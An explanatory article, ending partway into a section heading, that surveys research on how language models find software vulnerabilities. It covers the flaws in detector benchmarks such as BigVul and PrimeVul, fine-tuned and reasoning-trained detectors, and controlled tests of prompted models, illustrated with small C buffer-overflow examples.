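# What kind of reasoning lets language models find software vulnerabilities

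## What finding a vulnerability involves, and three explanations of how models do it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private data or running a stranger's commands. When a vulnerability becomes public, it normally gets a numbered record called a CVE. That record usually names a CWE, a category in the catalogue of weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE keeps. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,244 CVEs for 2025. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.

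Language models now find such flaws in software that many people have already checked. Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University used models to help find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that thousands of developers maintain and review. More than 20 of those bugs have CVE numbers so far. Yet for years, models that label a given piece of code vulnerable or safe, called detectors, did badly once researchers cleaned up the tests. Perhaps the successes and failures come from different kinds of reasoning, and telling them apart requires knowing what finding a vulnerability involves.

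### One function, and the code around it

The standard teaching example is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a block of memory of fixed size, and in the classic overflow, as MITRE's *CWE-120* defines it, a program copies input into a buffer without checking that the input fits. Here is an invented function in the programming language C:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
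    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The second line reserves 16 bytes. `strcpy`, a standard C function, copies text from `input` until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking the size of the destination. A 15-character name fits, with one byte left for the zero. A 16-character name writes one byte past the end of the buffer, and a 200-character name overwrites much more of what the program stores next to it. An overflow like this generally crashes the program, according to MITRE, and an attacker can often use it to run their own code.

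Whether `greet` is a vulnerability depends on code that isn't shown here. Suppose it belongs to a server. A message arrives from the network (the entry point), a parser splits it into fields, and one field, a name, goes to `greet` as `input`. If nothing limits the length of the name, untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, and anyone who can send the server a message can overflow the buffer. If the parser rejects names longer than 15 characters, `greet` is still carelessly written, but the overflow can't happen.

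### The stages of the work

Someone hunting for this flaw first has to choose where to look, which is hard in a large codebase. In *Security Code Review*, which is for students at Masaryk University, Švenda (2019) estimates that a good reviewer gets through 100 to 1,000 lines of code an hour. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so even at the faster rate, one person would need about 15 working years to read it once. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, call finding the right places to look a large part of security research.

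Next, the hunter suspects that this copy is unsafe. The hunter then has to show that an attacker's input can reach the copy with a harmful length, which means following data through the parser and every other caller. Finally, the hunter confirms the vulnerability, usually by running the program and making it misbehave. Agents, language models that use tools over many steps, can take much the same steps if their scaffold (the software that gives them tools, prompts and targets) allows it. Bajaj and colleagues divide their agents' work into reconnaissance, scoping, forming hypotheses and verifying them, followed by uses of the findings such as patching.

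Older tools cover parts of this, and agents often drive them.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Some static tools search for known bad patterns, while taint analysis follows attacker-controlled data through the program. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it has a vulnerability. The tools therefore approximate, and some of their alarms are false.

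Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, so it can only find bugs that those inputs trigger. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for more than 1,300 open-source projects, and serious bugs still go undetected for years.

A sanitizer confirms a bug automatically by stopping the program at an illegal memory access. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, for instance, adds checks at compile time that catch accesses outside a buffer or to memory the program has already released. Without a sanitizer, a small overflow may corrupt memory without stopping the program.

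### Three explanations

*Pattern matching* means judging code by its resemblance to code seen before, without working out what it does. Given `greet`, a pattern matcher answers "buffer overflow" because `strcpy` appears next to a small fixed array, and many tutorials give that answer for similar code. It doesn't work out that 16 characters is one too many or check where `input` comes from. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes such a model as a "pattern discriminator" that can flag code that looks vulnerable but can't reliably tell whether a particular flaw is there.

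*Program understanding* means working out which values and states a program can reach and comparing them with what the program is meant to do. In `greet`, the buffer holds 16 bytes and the copy writes one byte more than the length of the input, so the function is safe only if every caller keeps the input to 15 characters. The next step is to read the callers to check whether they do.

This kind of reading can find real bugs, such as one in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the code was meant to reuse an existing memory structure if it was large enough. The condition below the comment reversed the comparison and reused the structure when it was too small, so an ordinary program could cause a write past its end. The flaw shipped in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues, whose model found the bug, say it is trivial to see if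 you read the right lines with the right question in mind. A fuzzer would have had to vary the buffer sizes and the incoming network messages together to trigger it.

*Hypothesis-and-test search* means guessing how a program could be broken, then checking the guess by tracing or running the code. The searcher starts from something an attacker might want, such as overwriting memory, and guesses that a long name could do it. To test this, the searcher builds the server with a sanitizer and sends it a long name. If the sanitizer reports an illegal write, the guess was right. If nothing happens, the searcher finds out why (perhaps the parser cut the name short) and changes the guess or drops it. The guesses can be fairly poor, as long as they are quick to make and the test is reliable.

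In practice, these explanations nearly always combine. In the XNU work, the researchers prompted the model with every pairing of a kernel module and a known type of bug, which gave it a pattern to look for. The model then read the code to find candidate bugs, and a kernel with a built-in sanitizer was used to confirm them. To explain any particular success, it is useful to ask which of these steps the model needed.

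The word "pattern" covers a wide range. The simplest pattern may be the word `strcpy`. A more abstract one is a copy whose length depends on the source rather than the destination, whatever routine or loop does the copying. A still more abstract one might be a relation between distant parts of a program, where one part relies on a limit that another no longer enforces. A model can match the simplest pattern without knowing anything about the program, but to match the most abstract one it must already have worked out much of what the code does, which makes the distinction between pattern matching and program understanding unclear.

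### How human experts do it

People often say that models reason "like an attacker", and studies of vulnerability hunters help explain what that means. The most detailed of these studies, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), had 16 experts re-enact a recent job while an interviewer asked them about each decision. The experts were reverse engineers, who work out what a program does, typically without its source code. Twelve hunted vulnerabilities and the other four analysed malicious software.

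They worked in three phases. First they got an overview of the program, which 15 of the 16 did by listing its text strings and system functions to see which parts deserved attention. Then they scanned those parts for what the study calls beacons, recognisable details that let an expert guess a function's purpose without reading it line by line. Finally they ran experiments to test specific guesses and used the results to guide further scanning. Thirteen ran the program to check a hypothesis. When the code was simple or awkward to run, nine sometimes read it line by line instead, but the interviewers saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

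One participant suspected that a program could read memory it had never written. He traced the four paths through the relevant function. On two of them the program wrote the value, and on the other two the function returned an error code that made its caller exit before the read. He gave up the idea without running anything. He was doing hypothesis-and-test search, and he used only program understanding to test his hypothesis.

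The hypotheses came mostly from memory. Fifteen of the 16 formed them by noticing a similarity to something in their past work, and turned to slower investigation when nothing came to mind. Votipka and other colleagues had similarly found in 2018, from interviews with 25 testers and white-hat hackers (who look for flaws with the owner's permission), that these experts relied heavily on prior experience. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), also based on interviews, found that professional attackers-for-hire have a mental model of how the software ought to behave and look for operations that violate it. A bug they have recently read about can prompt them to search for similar ones, and they may overlook plentiful flaws in areas they have never habitually checked.

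Manuals for code auditors teach the same mixture. In one that Švenda summarises, an auditor can search the text of the code for risky routines and then inspect each match closely, or start at an entry point and trace malicious input forward.

Starting from a resemblance doesn't count against a model, because experts do it too. Experts differ in how they follow it up. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes an analyst who abandons a hypothesis when the program's behaviour contradicts it and who proves that input can reach the flaw, though it adds that experienced people also skip paths on a hunch. These accounts describe practice without ranking it. Votipka and colleagues say that a study like theirs can't show how common or effective any method is, and Glazunov and Brand note that a human workflow need not be the best one for a language model.

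### How far familiar patterns could go

CSET observes that most security flaws discovered each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and that a new class of vulnerability is uncommon. This makes pattern matching a more plausible explanation of how language models find vulnerabilities, because the models generalise from the code and bug reports in their training data.

Other counts support the observation, though they measure different things. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) looked at 58 zero-days that attackers had used and found only two that stood out as novel. Google (2023) classed 17 of the 41 zero-days exploited in 2022 as variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. "Variant" is a stricter standard than "similar", and more than half of the 41 did not meet it. The loosest measure of similarity is whether vulnerabilities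 belong to the same category. MITRE's catalogue has over 900 weaknesses, and its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the top 25 received 28,336 assignments in a dataset of 39,080 CVE records.

However, familiarity with a category of bug is only limited help in finding a particular one. Knowing that overflows are common doesn't reveal whether the parser in front of `greet` limits the length of the name. Familiarity can explain why a model flags a piece of code, but it explains much less well how the model turns out to be right. CSET itself judges that pattern matching alone is not enough to automate the work.

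### Predictions that separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher changes the code or the conditions.

| Change | Pattern matching | Program understanding | Hypothesis-and-test search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | Verdicts shift if the patterns are surface ones | No effect | Perhaps different first guesses, same confirmed bugs |
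| Patch the flaw | Still flags the code | Verdict changes to safe | The test no longer succeeds, so the claim falls |
| Remove the surrounding code | Little effect | Loses accuracy where safety depends on callers | Can guess, but can't show that input reaches the flaw |
| Forbid running the program | No effect | Little effect | More false alarms; only tracing is left |
| Present a wholly new type of bug | Misses it | Can find it if the intended behaviour is clear | Can find it if some guess leads there and a test reveals it |

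Renaming is the easiest of these to try, but passing it is the least informative because it only rules out reliance on surface patterns. The patch is more demanding because adding one line, `if (strlen(input) >= sizeof name) return;`, makes `greet` safe but leaves nearly all of its text unchanged. A model that judges by overall resemblance should therefore give both versions the same verdict. A paired test shows a model both versions and requires it to judge both correctly. A model could still pass by learning that a nearby length check usually means the code is safe, but it would miss the XNU bug, where the check was present but backwards.

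Removing a model's ability to run code without changing anything else is hard, and the nearest early example added that ability instead. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 originally gave models a whole source file and required a crashing input immediately, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length and gave them a code browser, a debugger and the ability to run scripts. On the buffer overflow tasks, with 20 attempts in each case, the score of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, rose from 0.20 under the original prompt to 1.00. The gain fits hypothesis-and-test search, but the models got room to reason and the means to test at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Every task also contained a bug, so the models didn't have to decide where to look.

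New types of bug are rare enough that few experiments can use them, and whether a bug counts as a new type depends on how abstractly we describe the known types.

### Reading the scores

Much of the evidence consists of three measures. Recall is the share of real bugs that a model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe code that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare bugs are in the code under test.

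On a test set of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. On a program with 10 vulnerable functions among 1,000, the same detector raises 9 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 8%. Its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed, but a person now has to read an average of twelve reports to find one bug.

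High recall alone doesn't show that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code, since a model that flags everything has perfect recall. Four of six leading general models came close to this on C code in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a benchmark study that also promotes its own specialised model. Their recall was at least 0.95, but their precision was at most 0.58. The study attributes the false positives to ordinary features of C, such as pointer arithmetic and manual memory management, which led the models to report flaws whether or not any were present. Low precision is a serious problem in security work. Glazunov and Brand consider precision a significant reason why fuzzing, which supplies a crashing input with each report, has spread much more widely than static analysis.

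## Detectors trained on labelled code, and what their scores measured

For most of the past decade, researchers who used machine learning to find vulnerabilities trained detectors on functions labelled vulnerable or safe, adjusting each model until its predictions matched the labels. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found 227 studies that used language models for detection between January 2020 and June 2025, 106 of them from 2024. Their results are hard to compare because the studies often used their own datasets, metrics and ways of dividing the data.

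Much of the evidence that models only match patterns comes from detectors like these, but some of it is about the tests rather than the models, and separating the two takes care.

### Labels from security fixes

Having experts read hundreds of thousands of functions would cost too much, so researchers usually take their labels from the history of open-source projects. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, and some commits fix a vulnerability. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Researchers take every function changed by such a fix and label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label the functions that the commit did not change as safe.

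The recipe assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a developer repairs `greet`, the example from the previous section, by giving it a second parameter for the length of the input. Every function that calls `greet` must now pass that length, so the commit changes those functions too, and the recipe labels them all vulnerable.

A typical detector splits a function into tokens (short sequences of characters), turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through a neural network. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the function is vulnerable. Training adjusts the network to bring that number closer to the label. Most later detectors start from a model already trained on a large amount of code, which is then trained further, or fine-tuned, on the labelled functions.

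This procedure does not require the detector to give a reason for its verdict. If the vulnerable functions in the training set tend to be long, or to come from a project with unusual variable names, the detector can use function length or variable names to predict the label, just as it can use a missing length check.

### The early systems

VulDeePecker (2018) was an early deep-learning detector. Its dataset has about 61,600 samples of C and C++ code, 17,700 of them vulnerable, mostly with buffer errors or mismanaged resources. Part of the data came from a US government collection of synthetic test programs. When Risse and Böhme (2023) reused the dataset for *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, they had to remove duplicates and giveaways, such as comments above vulnerable functions that contained the word "bad".

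Devign (2019) used real code from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Four security researchers spent 600 hours deciding which commits fixed vulnerabilities. Its model was a graph neural network that received each function as a graph of its syntax, control flow and data flow. Later detectors reached up to 70% accuracy on the dataset of about 26,400 functions, where always answering "safe" would score about 54%.

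LineVul (2022) fine-tuned a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on BigVul, a large dataset of C and C++ functions. Published scores on BigVul became very high. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the best as an F1 score of 96.46%, from a detector called DeepDFA. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

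### Wrong labels

In 2021 Chakraborty and colleagues published "Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection: Are We There Yet?", along with ReVeal, a new dataset of real code. Ding and colleagues list the paper among several studies which pointed out that detectors often classified code correctly using features unrelated to the cause of the vulnerability.

Croft and colleagues then found that at least 20% of Devign's labels and 45.7% of BigVul's were inaccurate, as Risse and colleagues report, and that many samples were duplicates, some with contradictory labels. Two later checks looked only at functions labelled vulnerable, where errors are more common. Ding and colleagues had three people vote on 50 functions per dataset, and took some of their figures from the DiverseVul team's earlier check. Two security researchers on Risse and colleagues' team independently read 100 functions from each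 of three datasets, which took more than 150 hours.

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were right (Ding and colleagues) | "Vulnerable" labels that were right (Risse and colleagues) | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | not checked | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 3.3% |
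| PrimeVul | 86–92% | not checked | 0% |

Knock-on changes, like those to the callers of `greet`, account for 38% to 66% of the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found, depending on the dataset. In Devign, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits that somebody had mistaken for security fixes.

The checks also gave different results. Risse and Böhme had earlier judged 68 of 100 "vulnerable" labels in Devign to be right, compared with 47% and 24% in the table. Part of the difference comes from the rules the checkers used. Ding and colleagues, for example, rejected a label if the vulnerability was spread across several functions. Still, the checkers had the fix and often a CVE record, while a detector is given only the function, and they didn't agree on how many of the functions were vulnerable.

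With this many wrong labels, a detector can score high only by reproducing the errors. In the BigVul sample that Risse and colleagues read, 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable really were. A perfect detector would flag only those 39, so its recall against the labels would be 39%, and its F1 would be only about 56% even with perfect precision. To reach an F1 of 96%, a detector has to flag most of the mislabelled functions too. It must have learned to predict which functions carry the label, including those that developers changed for reasons unrelated to any flaw in them. The sample is small, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of 40 points.

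### Two forms of leakage

Leakage lets a model score well by remembering code instead of analysing it. The simpler form comes from how researchers split the labelled data into training and test sets. LineVul and several other detectors used the same public split of BigVul, in which about one in eight vulnerable test functions has an exact copy in the training set.

Near copies are harder to count. A random split can put the patched version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split scatters those functions across both sets. Ding and colleagues call this problem "time travel", because the detector trains on later code and is then tested on earlier code. Removing copies, keeping each commit's functions in the same set and putting only the newest commits in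 the test set largely solves it.

None of this prevents leakage through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from public text and code. Even if all the labelled fine-tuning examples are old, the pretraining data may include the test functions, their fixes and public descriptions of the bugs. Researchers can look for this leakage by comparing a model's results on bugs disclosed before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff would suggest that the earlier results depended partly on memorization.

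Neither the PrimeVul study nor *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, the most recent large study of fine-tuned detectors covered here, makes this comparison, so we don't know how much pretraining exposure contributed to the detectors' scores. But exposure should normally raise a score, so it is a poor explanation for the low ones.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix both the labels and the leakage. They merged four existing datasets and removed duplicates, including those that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one that a security commit changed, or if the bug's description in the US National Vulnerability Database identified it. This left 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The oldest 80% went into the training set and the newest 10% into the test set.

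Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 was 68.26% when tested on BigVul and 3.09% when tested on PrimeVul. This drop exaggerates the effect of a cleaner test, because PrimeVul also differed from the model's training data. When they trained the model on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%.

The fairer comparison is therefore between 68% and 18%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference comes from better labels, fewer duplicates, newer code or rarer vulnerabilities. The other four fine-tuned open models showed the same pattern.

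Accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the BigVul-trained StarCoder2 classified 97.1% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set correctly. Always answering "safe" would have scored 97.3%. Ding and colleagues also measured how many vulnerabilities each detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, and the PrimeVul-trained StarCoder2 missed 90%.

PrimeVul's paired test has 564 vulnerable functions, each with a patched version that shares at least 80% of its text. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, classified both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. Random guessing gets both right in about 23% of pairs. That comparison is a little unfair to StarCoder2, which rarely flags anything because vulnerable functions were rare in its training data.

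The pairs where its two verdicts differed are more informative. There were only about 20, and it correctly flagged only the unpatched version in 13 and wrongly flagged only the patched one in 7, which is weak evidence that it noticed the patches at all.

Different training did not help much. Ding and colleagues tested UniXcoder, a smaller code model, which classified both versions correctly in 1.6% of pairs after ordinary fine-tuning. When training weighted errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily, the model still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities if limited to flagging at most 0.5% of safe functions. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent vulnerable and safe functions more differently, raised its share of correct pairs to 2.3% at best. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, classified 1.2% of pairs correctly after fine-tuning.

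### Edits that change nothing, and counts that predict as well

If a detector relies on surface features, changing the code without changing its behaviour should worsen the detector's predictions. Risse and Böhme tested six detectors with 11 such changes, including renaming the function, reordering its parameters, and inserting white space, comments or code that never runs. On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on Devign and F1 fell by 4.3 points on VulDeePecker's data. These losses are modest, but the Devign detectors scored at most about 15 points higher than always answering "safe" would.

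Researchers often add edited copies of functions to the training data so that a detector learns to ignore the edits. In this study, doing so recovered 69% of the lost performance on Devign and 66% on VulDeePecker's data when the training and test functions had the same kind of edit. When the edits were of different kinds, the loss grew by 30% on Devign and 78% on VulDeePecker's data.

The detectors had apparently learned to ignore one particular edit. A detector that worked out what the code does would not need separate training on white-space changes and on renamed functions.

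Risse and Böhme also paired Devign's vulnerable functions with their patched versions. On average, the six detectors did worse than random guessing at telling them apart. Some of that failure is due to Devign's labels, which the pairs inherit. A detector can't find a flaw in a function that was wrongly labelled vulnerable, and Ding and colleagues found that only 36% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign really were.

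In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) investigated which features the detectors might be using. Code metrics, long used in software engineering, are simple measurements of a program, such as the number of loops, local variables or `goto` statements. The researchers computed 23 metrics for each PrimeVul function and trained conventional classifiers on those numbers alone.

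Together, the 23 code metrics gave an F1 of 20.32%. The best of five fine-tuned language models, UniXcoder, scored 20.69%, and LineVul scored 18.48%. Random guessing scored about 4%. The number of local variables alone gave over 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 metrics.

Two detectors can have the same score and still work differently, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further checks. Adding the metrics to the language models changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, which suggests that the models already had the same information. The models' verdicts also correlated with the metrics. The researchers then compared versions of each function from the project's history to test whether changes in the metrics predicted changes in the model's output. For the three smaller models, with about 125 million parameters each, the metrics explained 25% to 42% of the variation.

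For the two models with about 7 billion parameters, they explained almost none. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features, because models that analysed the code more deeply should have scored better. That is plausible, but they infer it from the poor scores, and the experiment doesn't identify what the larger models use.

Counting variables is a reasonable way to guess where bugs are, because long, complicated functions have more room for mistakes. But a count can't show that a particular flaw exists, and relying on it may make a detector less accurate on patched code. The one-line fix to `greet` adds a branch and a `return` statement, so a detector that rates complex code as riskier would probably give the safe version a slightly higher risk score.

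### The missing context

High scores on BigVul and low scores on PrimeVul are also hard to interpret because the detector is given only one function at a time. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether an isolated function is vulnerable.

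After setting aside the mislabelled functions, Risse and colleagues had 151 that were vulnerable. Two researchers checked whether each function's own code was enough to establish that it was vulnerable, and found that it never was. For example, one function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero (CVE-2021-29599). Nothing in the function prevents a zero, but its callers might.

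Most often, the missing information was what some other function does (43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or which values the arguments can take (40% to 47%). The team then tried to imagine a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

They argue that the right verdict depends on code the detector never receives, so detectors must get their high scores from something else that happens to correlate with the labels.

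To show that the datasets contain such shortcuts, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appears in a function. It had no information about word order, so it couldn't tell whether a length check came before or after a copy. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul and 62% on Devign, about 10 and 6 points below the best published detectors. On DiverseVul, though, it reached only 11%, against 48% for the best detector, so word counts can't explain every result.

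This argument has a gap, because code that doesn't prove a vulnerability can still be evidence for one. Dividing by an unchecked function parameter is more dangerous than dividing by a constant, and an unlimited copy into a small buffer is a bad sign whatever the callers do. A detector that learned these patterns would beat random guessing without exploiting quirks of the dataset.

The BigVul scores are suspicious because they are so high and because the labels they match are so often wrong. A score above chance isn't suspicious in itself, although missing context limits how well a detector can do without relying on spurious features. Risse and colleagues say they have shown that the datasets allow detectors to rely on such features, but have not proved that the leading detectors do.

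So training on isolated functions teaches models little program understanding. If a function's vulnerability depends on its callers, analysing the function carefully may predict its label no better than counting its words. A different training task might produce a different kind of detector, so the failures don't establish what language models can learn.

A high score on these tests isn't evidence of understanding, and a low score is only weak evidence of its absence, since a human expert often couldn't tell from the same input whether a function is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues, whose PrimeVul benchmark includes the same task, concede that it may be impossible. Paired tests have less of this problem, because both versions of a function usually have much the same callers and differ mainly in the patch.

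Risse and colleagues suggest changing the task. A detector could decline to answer when the function alone isn't enough to decide, receive the whole repository as context, or state the condition under which the function would be vulnerable. For `greet`, that condition would be an input of 16 characters or more, and somebody could then check whether any caller can pass one.

### Fine-tuning larger models

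UniXcoder and LineVul are tiny by current standards, and newer models might learn something better from the same kind of data. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. It looked for signs of pattern matching, a failure it calls the "Semantic Trap".

The researchers made two datasets from the same pool of about 24,700 vulnerable functions. The safe examples were patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated safe functions in the other. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset, once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, wrote the example reasoning.

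Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 83.65% without written reasoning when it was trained and tested with unrelated safe functions. But the same detector flagged 94% of patched functions as vulnerable, and the other four models flagged 94% to 95%.

Training with reasoning brought these false-positive rates down to between 40% and 65%. The study treats this as an improvement that costs some recall. But a model can also lower its false-positive rate by flagging less of everything, so it helps to compare how often it flags vulnerable functions with how often it flags patched ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the paired data:

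| Safe examples in training | Written reasoning | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | No | 97.46% | 94.38% | 3.08 |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 63.42% | 59.70% | 3.72 |
| Patched versions | No | 72.41% | 62.48% | 9.93 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 49.30% | 42.95% | 6.35 |

Reasoning made the model flag far less code when the training data contained unrelated functions, but it hardly improved the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. Reasoning made less difference when the training data included patched versions. Four of the five models showed this pattern. At least for Qwen3-8B, including patches in the training data helped more than reasoning did, but the detector still flagged 62% of the patched code.

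F1 is a poor measure on the paired data because about 56% of the functions are vulnerable. Flagging every function as vulnerable would give an F1 of about 72%, higher than any model reached after training on the pairs.

A discrepancy in the results suggests some caution about the 94% figure. The Qwen3-8B detector that trained on unrelated safe functions flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test set and 97% in the other, even though both datasets draw on the same vulnerable functions. This could happen if the detector had trained on some of the vulnerable functions in the paired test. It might then have flagged their patched versions because they were nearly identical to code it had memorized. That would still be pattern matching, but it would be narrower, relying on similarity to particular functions rather than on general features of vulnerable code.

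Reasoning did make the detectors steadier under semantics-preserving changes. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points without reasoning, and by about one point at most with it. Detectors without reasoning also did slightly worse when a patch changed less of the text, but the correlations were very weak. Small patches are harder for anyone to notice, so this adds little evidence for the trap.

### Whether training on reasoning escapes the problem

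The way GPT-5.4 wrote the training examples may explain part of the disappointing result. It received the correct label, the category of weakness and the developer's description of the fix, and then explained why the label was correct. The fine-tuned model has none of this information when it analyses a new function. It may learn to write text that reads like a security analysis and ends in a verdict, without learning how to work out the right one.

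The mistakes in the models' written reasoning fit this reading. False alarms often came with misread control flow or invented claims about what a library function does. When the detectors missed a vulnerability, the reasoning often contained a misapplied definition of a weakness or left out a concurrency problem. Another language model sorted these errors into categories, so the proportions are rough. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the verdict.

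Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) generated the training examples for *VulnLLM-R* differently. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analysed the code and reached their own verdicts, and the researchers discarded reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They wrote extra guidance for types of weakness that the two models often got wrong. They then trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on the remaining reasoning. The code ranged from short synthetic functions to vulnerabilities spread over several files, and included patched versions of the vulnerable code.

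A model that reasons badly will still often be right when the only options are "vulnerable" and "safe". VulnLLM-R also has to name the CWE, which makes lucky answers rarer, but checking that answer doesn't check the reasoning behind it. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) criticises earlier evaluations in general for not assessing the model's rationale.

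Nie and colleagues report that VulnLLM-R outperforms many larger reasoning models on datasets covering more than 50 CWEs. A version trained only on Python, C and C++ also worked on Java and on CWEs absent from its training data. They did not observe this generalization in models without reasoning.

This transfer to another language is the best evidence so far that a trained detector can learn more than surface features of code. Variable names and the habits of particular projects are unlikely to carry over. A more abstract pattern, such as the use of an unchecked length, might carry over because many categories of weakness have the same underlying logic across languages. However, the transfer doesn't establish that the model works out which values a program can reach.

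Nie and colleagues also found that their model didn't need longer reasoning or several attempts at each function, although both often help in mathematics and general programming. This is slightly at odds with the idea that models find vulnerabilities mainly through step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps deciding whether a single function is vulnerable doesn't take many steps.

Better training doesn't give a model access to calling code that is missing from its input. *SecCodePRM* (2026), another 7-billion-parameter model specialised for code security, had the highest F1 of the systems compared on incomplete pieces of code. Several general models missed many vulnerabilities in such code. But the less code a detector receives, the more its prediction must depend on what is usually true of similar code.

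Nie and colleagues dealt with this by putting VulnLLM-R inside an agent. For each function, the agent uses the static analysis tool CodeQL to retrieve related functions and the paths by which other code calls it. The model then judges the function with this context. On five real projects, the agent outperformed both CodeQL and the fuzzer AFL++. It also found 15 zero-days in the latest versions of five popular repositories.

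Those bugs were unknown, so the model couldn't have memorized a label or a public report for them. That makes them stronger evidence than a benchmark score. But the agent had both a model trained on reasoning and access to the surrounding code, and earlier detectors had neither. Finding out which mattered more would require giving the same retrieved code to a detector trained only on labels.

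## Controlled tests of prompted models: altered code and audited explanations

The detectors in the previous section learned their task from labelled functions. General language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can attempt it without that training. A researcher pastes in some code and asks whether it is vulnerable. These models can also explain their answers in writing, so researchers can check the explanation as well as the verdict.

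In some tests, researchers make harmless edits to the code or remove the flaw, then check whether the model's verdict changes only when the flaw is removed. In others, a person or another model compares the model's stated reason with the known cause of the bug, and a correct verdict with a wrong reason counts as a failure.

### One program and two edits

Ullah, Han and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, used a program like this one, shortened here:

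```c
char *encode(char *input) {
    char *out = malloc(4 * 32 + 1);
    if (strlen(input) >= 32) exit(1);
    /* copy input to out, writing each '&' as "&amp;" */
    return out;
}
```

The function reserves four bytes for each of 32 characters, plus one for the terminating zero, and rejects inputs of 32 characters or more. But the code for an ampersand is five characters long, so an input of 31 ampersands needs 156 bytes, and the buffer has 129.

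Adding blank lines to the code doesn't change what it does, but replacing the 4 with a 5 enlarges the buffer to 161 bytes and removes the flaw.

A model that works out the sizes should call the original and the version with blank lines vulnerable, and the version with the larger buffer safe. Hypothesis-and-test search should give the same answers, because a string of ampersands overflows the buffer in the first two programs and fits in the third. A pattern matcher should wrongly call the version with the larger buffer vulnerable, because it looks almost identical to the original. The blank lines may also cause errors, depending on how superficial the matcher's patterns are.

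Chat-bison, a chat model from Google's PaLM 2 family, classified the original function as vulnerable but switched to safe when the researchers added blank lines. Its first answer was correct, but its explanation attributed the vulnerability to inputs longer than 32 characters, which the function rejects.

### Harmless edits that change the answer

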